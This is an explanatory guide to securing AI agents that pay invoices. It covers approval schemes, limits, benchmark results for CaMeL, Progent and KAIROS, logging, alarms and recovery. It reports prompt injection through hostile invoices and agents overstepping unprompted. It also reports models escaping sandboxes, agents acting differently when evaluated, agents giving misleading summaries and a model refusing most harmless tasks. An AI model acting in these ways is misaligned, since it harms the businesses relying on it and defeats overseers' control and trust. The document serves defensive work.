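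**Approval by someone else.** Rare, costly actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details, suit approval by someone other than the agent's user. The user wants the task finished and may have been approving the agent's requests all morning, while another person has less reason to hurry. AWS adopted a similar rule after the Kiro outage, and half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey required extra human review for high-risk changes. The approver needs information that doesn't come only from the agent, so a manager should see the supplier's original request and the record of the phone call as well as the agent's summary. Unbroken agreement can be a sign that the second approval is failing. A manager who has approved 300 changes in a row, each within a few seconds, is effectively not providing a second check.

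**A plan approved in advance.** NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for agents as a way to reduce consent fatigue. For the clerk's task, a manager could approve the week's forty payments as one list, and the accounting system would refuse any others. The list should come from the purchase orders rather than from the agent, because an agent that has read a false invoice could include it.

People seem to engage more with plans than with requests for individual permissions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of the plan rejections probably reflect a preference for different work rather than a safety concern, but they at least show that somebody read the plan.

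This method works poorly for jobs whose steps nobody can foresee, such as investigating why a system has failed. It also fails when the plan is vague. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its early classifier had missed. In most of them, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to the code had not agreed to overwriting its history. If the agent never needs an exception, the plan is probably too vague. Constant requests for exceptions mean that the plan didn't fit the job.

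**Actions that someone can undo.** Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files in the user's project without a check, because developers keep earlier versions and can review the changes. Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel a reversible action and a chance to undo it afterwards. The clerk's company could hold all queued payments until four o'clock and send them to the bank together. People would then have a few hours to cancel a payment before the money leaves, since it may be impossible to recover once it reaches a fraudster's account.

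Users need to know which actions they can reverse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission requests make this clearer. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may be tired. A delay protects nobody unless someone looks at the queue. If the company keeps finding errors the day after payment and nobody has ever cancelled anything before four o'clock, the delay has become a formality. Undoing an action also has limits, since deleting a sent email from the clerk's mailbox does not remove it from the recipient's.

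**Volume limits** replace the cap that human fatigue used to provide, and they suit actions that do little harm singly but a lot in bulk. If the clerk's company never made more than 60 payments in a day over the past year, it could stop the agent at 70 until a person has looked into it. It should also limit the total amount paid, since one huge payment would stay within a limit on the number of payments. Both limits have to apply to all the company's agents together. Anthropic counts failures in a similar way, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

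A limit set too low stops legitimate work at the end of the month, and staff may respond by raising it permanently. A thief who knows the limit can stay just below it, so small losses can continue for a long time. Some actions should have a much lower limit than past volumes suggest. Meta's system should never have sent a reset link to an address that was not on the account, so the right limit was zero. A simple counter could have raised the alarm at the first such link.

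## Testing the controls and watching the agent at work

Suppose the clerk's company has given the agent its own account, set the accounting system to compare each payment with a purchase order, and capped the day's total payments. Before the agent handles real money, a tester should run it on a copy of the accounting system with invented invoices, including some that contain instructions to software. The tester repeats the runs with and without each control, each time counting the tasks the agent completed, the harmful actions it attempted and how many of those took effect.

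The illustrative results below are for 100 runs, each with one hostile invoice.

| | No control | Text filter | Payment check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Harmful payments attempted | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| Harmful payments that went through | 40 | 15 | 0 |

The filter removes suspicious text before the agent reads it, so the agent attempts fewer harmful payments, but every one it attempts goes through. The payment check leaves the agent as easy to mislead as before but blocks the harmful payments. Testers need to count both attempted and completed payments, because attempts alone would make the check look useless, and completed payments alone would hide how much now depends on that single check. They also need the runs without controls, because if no harmful payment goes through in those runs, the hostile invoices were too weak to test the controls.

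A control that refuses all payments stops every harmful one, so the tester also has to count wrongly refused actions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its controls cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7%. It puts the rate of wrongly refused actions at 20.4% before a case-by-case review and 11.1% after it.

Some runs should contain no hostile text, because an agent can exceed its authority without anyone misleading it. In Goel's experiment, the short list of permitted tools that ended unprompted overreach also lowered task completion from 70% to 60%. Filtering hostile text did not reduce task completion, but it was much less effective and added about 54 minutes of running time because the agent kept retrying to get around the removed content. Averaging the runs with and without hostile text would have hidden that unprompted overreach was solved but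 overreach caused by hostile text was not.

### AgentDojo

Most published experiments on misled agents use the same benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four settings: an office with email and calendars, a workplace chat, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and a set of attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The first version paired tasks with goals from the same setting to produce 629 security cases.

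AgentDojo reports how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes during one, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. Ordinary code determines these results by checking the final state of the simulated accounts and mailboxes. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

The scores count goals attackers achieved, not actions the agent attempted. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that even a harmful action that goes through may not count, for instance if the agent had not yet read the data the attacker wanted. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a different flaw, which is that in some cases the hostile text replaces information the agent needs, such as the contents of a bill, so no agent could complete the task, however well protected.

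### Limiting actions with CaMeL and Progent

Two designs from 2025 assume that hostile text will reach a model, and they limit what can happen next. CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two language models. Based on the description in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), it would pay a bill as follows.

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the bill, and writes a short program: open the bill, extract the payee and the amount, make the payment.
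2. Ordinary software runs the program. It gives the bill to a second model, which has no tools and can only return the requested details.
3. The software records where each detail came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the details and their origins against the company's policies.

An instruction hidden in the bill cannot add a step, because the model that plans the steps never receives the bill. The bill can still supply a false account number, so the payment's safety depends on the policy in step 4. For the clerk's agent, that policy should require the account number to come from the accounting system.

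*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks each of its tool calls against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request, specifying which tools the agent may use and with which values. A rule might allow chat messages only to the user's own account. As the agent learns more about the task, the model proposes new rules, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether they narrow or expand the agent's permissions. Narrower rules take effect at once, but wider ones need approval.

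With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have few decisions to make.

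### What other teams found

In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested both designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent and compared them with their own system.

| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed during attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

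Progent let through many more attacks here than in its developers' test. CaMeL stopped almost all of them, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without a control. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar pattern. With CaMeL, none of 629 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks. With Progent, 24 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 59. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as maintaining "comparable task performance", which is hard to reconcile with these results.

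Part of the difference probably comes from the setup. CaMeL's planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe every tool's output format in advance to get reasonable results. Hempel and colleagues ran all the controls without a human, so nobody could approve a legitimate action that a control had blocked. Progent's results also depend on who writes the rules. *Bounded Agents* used handwritten rules with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and recorded no successful attacks in the settings it could test.

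CaMeL's remaining drawbacks come from fixing the plan in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failed tasks needed a step that became apparent only after the agent had read something. This matters less for matching invoices, which follows the same steps every week, than for a request to deal with whatever is in the inbox.

Both designs also work best with tools that have clear names and fields. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted them to an agent that types into a computer's command line. With Progent, the agent completed 64% to 75% fewer tasks on three of the four models for which this was measured. A simplified control based on CaMeL hardly changed the attack rate. These results apply only to the adaptations, but they are another reason to give the clerk's agent a payment tool instead of a command line.

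### Later designs

Several 2026 experiments tested ways to get similar protection while losing fewer completed tasks. One approach is to decide whether to allow each tool call, instead of choosing a set of tools for the whole task. In one AgentDojo setting, *NOMOS* (2026) found that removing tools the task did not seem to need lowered task completion by 20.8 percentage points and still let 11.8% of attacks succeed. Its own check on each call stopped every attack and lowered task completion by 8.3 points.

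KAIROS postpones uncertain decisions about an agent's actions. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and a monitor outside it handles every file change and network request. The monitor releases what the policy clearly allows and holds anything doubtful while the agent continues working on a temporary copy. A separate language model or a person decides later, when the consequences are easier to see. A refused change never leaves the virtual machine. If the agent needs the answer to a request immediately, the monitor must get a decision before sending it.

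When Hempel and colleagues made the monitor refuse every doubtful action, the attack rate hardly changed, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. Holding doubtful actions instead of refusing them therefore preserved about half of the agent's useful work. In another test, an automated attacker revised its text after each attempt, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The benchmarks use simulated tools, so these results measure how well KAIROS decides, not whether an agent could break out of the virtual machine.

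Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, addresses that danger and mentions OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in the proxy that was their only way out. Alhindi's system uses seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose main security properties have been mathematically proved for certain configurations. The kernel controls access through capabilities like those Hardy favoured. Alhindi's example is a team of agents that pays a firm's suppliers. The agent that reads suppliers' email can open the inbox but has no payment tool. One agent can approve payments and another can make them, so neither can pay anyone alone.

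On AgentDojo, these limits cut successful attacks from 48% to 7% without a significant loss of completed tasks. Even when the attacker controlled the agent's code, the kernel blocked 73% of attacks. But the approval agent can still approve a false invoice, because its capability lets it use the approval function and the kernel cannot check whether an invoice is genuine.

CaMeL is also weaker in teams of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied it separately to each agent in a team and found that one agent could put text from an untrusted document into its instructions to the next, which treated the text as trusted. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. On a different benchmark, CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of tasks completed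 by 21.6 points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

The averages don't show how much the models differed. Even without CaMeL, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 949 cases, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still work. Without CaMeL, attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded in only 1.5% of cases, but that model also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. A company that looked only at the attack success rate could mistake such refusals for good security.

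None of these experiments tested a full zero-trust deployment, with an identity system, device checks and a policy decision point in front of every application. AEGIS, the monitoring system by Li and colleagues, comes closest, but its live tests used only one server and the team's own attacks. The AgentDojo percentages help compare controls, but they do not predict how often a protected office will lose money.

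### Agents that overstep unprompted

AgentDojo's attacks all come through text that the agent reads, so its scores do not measure how often an agent overreaches unprompted. To measure that, a tester can give the agent an ordinary task and access to tools or files it does not need, as Goel did with the command tool, and count how often the agent uses them.

A company cannot assume that its sandbox will contain an agent that oversteps its limits. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model use a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity.

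Agents may also behave better in a test than at work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may show some awareness of being evaluated and change their behaviour to get good results. A good score is therefore weak grounds for giving an agent more access.

Testing the controls directly avoids much of this problem. Without involving the model, a tester can use the agent's credentials to submit a forbidden payment to the accounting system, which should refuse it. The result does not depend on what the agent suspects, and it remains valid if the company later switches to another model.

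### How small failure rates add up

A control that fails once in a hundred attempts may look good in a test and still fail in use. If each exposure has a probability p of causing a failure, and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n exposures is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each exposure, the chance of at least one failure in 200 exposures is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An exposure is a piece of hostile text that could mislead the agent or, for unprompted overreach, any task that gives it an opportunity to overstep.

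| Failure rate per exposure | 20 exposures | 200 exposures | 2,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A test with no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. For the 949 cases without a successful attack, Peters-Gill and colleagues calculate that the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 200 hostile texts would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. A company needs roughly 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%, and that confidence extends only to hostile text like the text it tested.

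An agent's responses are often not independent. Suppose a fraudster sends the clerk's agent 200 copies of the same false invoice, each for $5,000. If the agent's responses are independent and 1% of the copies fool it, the company loses two payments, or $10,000, on average. But the agent may respond the same way to every copy. In the extreme case, it has a 99% chance of paying none of them and a 1% chance of paying all 200. The average loss is still $10,000, and the chance of any loss falls from 87% to 1%, but paying all 200 would cost $1 million, which could ruin a small company.

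Real exposures will usually fall between these extremes. The failure rate can also change, because a fraudster may revise the invoice until one version works. The company therefore needs to know how much it could lose in one bad day as well as how often the agent fails. A daily cap of $20,000 would do little to reduce losses from scattered failures, but it would cut the loss from $1 million to $20,000 on the day the agent accepts all 200 invoices.

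### Logs that show more than a name

Once the agent is at work, each log entry should include the names of both the agent and the person it acts for. The system that checked the agent's credentials must supply these names, since a misled agent might give the wrong one. In Alhindi's design, the kernel labels every call with a number that identifies the calling agent and that the agent cannot change. The payment ledger uses this number and ignores any name in the request.

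Correct names in the log are still not enough, because misuse under a trusted agent's identity produces entries that look legitimate, as in the purchasing scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. The same happens if someone steals the agent's key. An investigator also needs to see why the agent took the action. For example, an entry for a false payment might read as follows:

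| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent |
| Acting for | The clerk |
| Task | Match this week's invoices and queue payments |
| Action | Queue $4,800 to a supplier on file |
| Source of the account number | Email attachment received that morning |
| Decision | Allowed |

Only the source of the account number looks wrong. Without that field, the entry would resemble every other payment of the week.

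When several agents share a task, separate logs may not show which of them caused an error, so the agencies recommend a single log of everything that passes between agents. They advise running agents in environments that cannot write to the logs, and having a person review any request to delete records before it takes effect. AEGIS also links its records cryptographically, which makes later tampering detectable. Full logs can be very large and repetitive, so the clerk's company could keep every payment and access decision for years and the agent's lengthy working notes for a few months.

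### Alarms made for people

Security teams often set alarms for unusual behaviour, such as an account that is active at three in the morning or opens hundreds of files in an hour. An agent may do both on an ordinary day, constantly setting off false alarms. Exempting the agent's account stops them, but a thief using that account then goes unnoticed.

Defining normal behaviour separately for each agent helps with this, but the agencies warn that detection tuned to normal behaviour may miss an impostor until something is clearly wrong. In Li and colleagues' simulation, a defence that analysed each agent's behaviour separately detected none of the four attacks. The hijacked agents largely kept to their usual roles, and software could detect some of the misuse only by comparing several agents.

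The more useful alarms compare the agent's actions with records it does not control. The clerk's company can match payments against purchase orders each evening and check the bank's list of transfers against the accounting system's log. The agencies also recommend flagging differences between what an agent says it will do and what it does, and checking its reports against system logs. Hossen's agents gave misleading summaries in several runs, so staff should not close an alarm just because the agent reports that nothing is wrong.

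### Stopping the agent

The response can match the seriousness of the alarm. AEGIS slows an agent for a minor violation, withdraws its access to shared files for a moderate one and suspends its work for a severe one. For a critical violation, it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials. The clerk's company could start by withdrawing the agent's right to queue payments, so that it can still read purchase orders while somebody investigates.

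A manager should be able to stop one agent without stopping them all, or they may hesitate to stop it. In Alhindi's system, a supervisor program can stop any one agent while the rest keep working. In an office, the agent's separate account makes this possible.

The company should practise revoking the agent's access and measure the time from the alarm to the last action that any system accepts. Suppose the agent queues four payments a minute and its token lasts ten minutes. If the accounting system never receives the revocation notice, the agent can queue another forty payments, the whole week's work, before the token expires. The drill should also cover scripts and scheduled jobs that the agent created, since they may keep running under other credentials.

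### Putting things right

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to one that behaved well, but restoring the agent does not reverse what it did. Somebody has to use the log to find every change made under its identity since the failure began, including changes that looked harmless. For the clerk's agent, this means cancelling queued payments, calling the bank about any already sent, and comparing suppliers' details with a copy from before the incident. Any work by other agents or colleagues that relied on its output needs checking too.

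The hostile invoice may still be in the mailbox. If the company restarts the agent without removing the invoice, the agent may read it again and make the same mistake. Staff should keep a copy where no agent can open it, because investigators will need it and testers can use it in the next round of tests.

### Signs that a control is failing

A control that never blocks anything may be working or broken. To find out, the company can regularly send a harmless test payment that the accounting system should refuse. If the payment goes through, the control is off or something has bypassed it.

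Another sign is an action without a matching decision. If the accounting system recorded 43 payments and the gateway approved 40, three bypassed the gateway. The agent might have used the clerk's browser session, or a forgotten script might still be running. This comparison is easy to automate, and nobody has to judge whether a payment looks suspicious.

A growing number of exceptions or very quick approvals is also a warning. The agencies suggest prioritizing cases in which a guardrail was triggered or a reviewer refused an action. They add that unusually poor performance can mean someone has compromised the agent. If the agent suddenly completes fewer tasks, the cause might be a fault in a supplier's website or an instruction that has diverted it to other work, and the log should help tell which.

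The company should repeat the original tests whenever it changes the model, a tool or a permission. Goel's and Hempel's results came from particular models and sets of tools and may not hold for others. The company's own earlier results may likewise not hold after an update.
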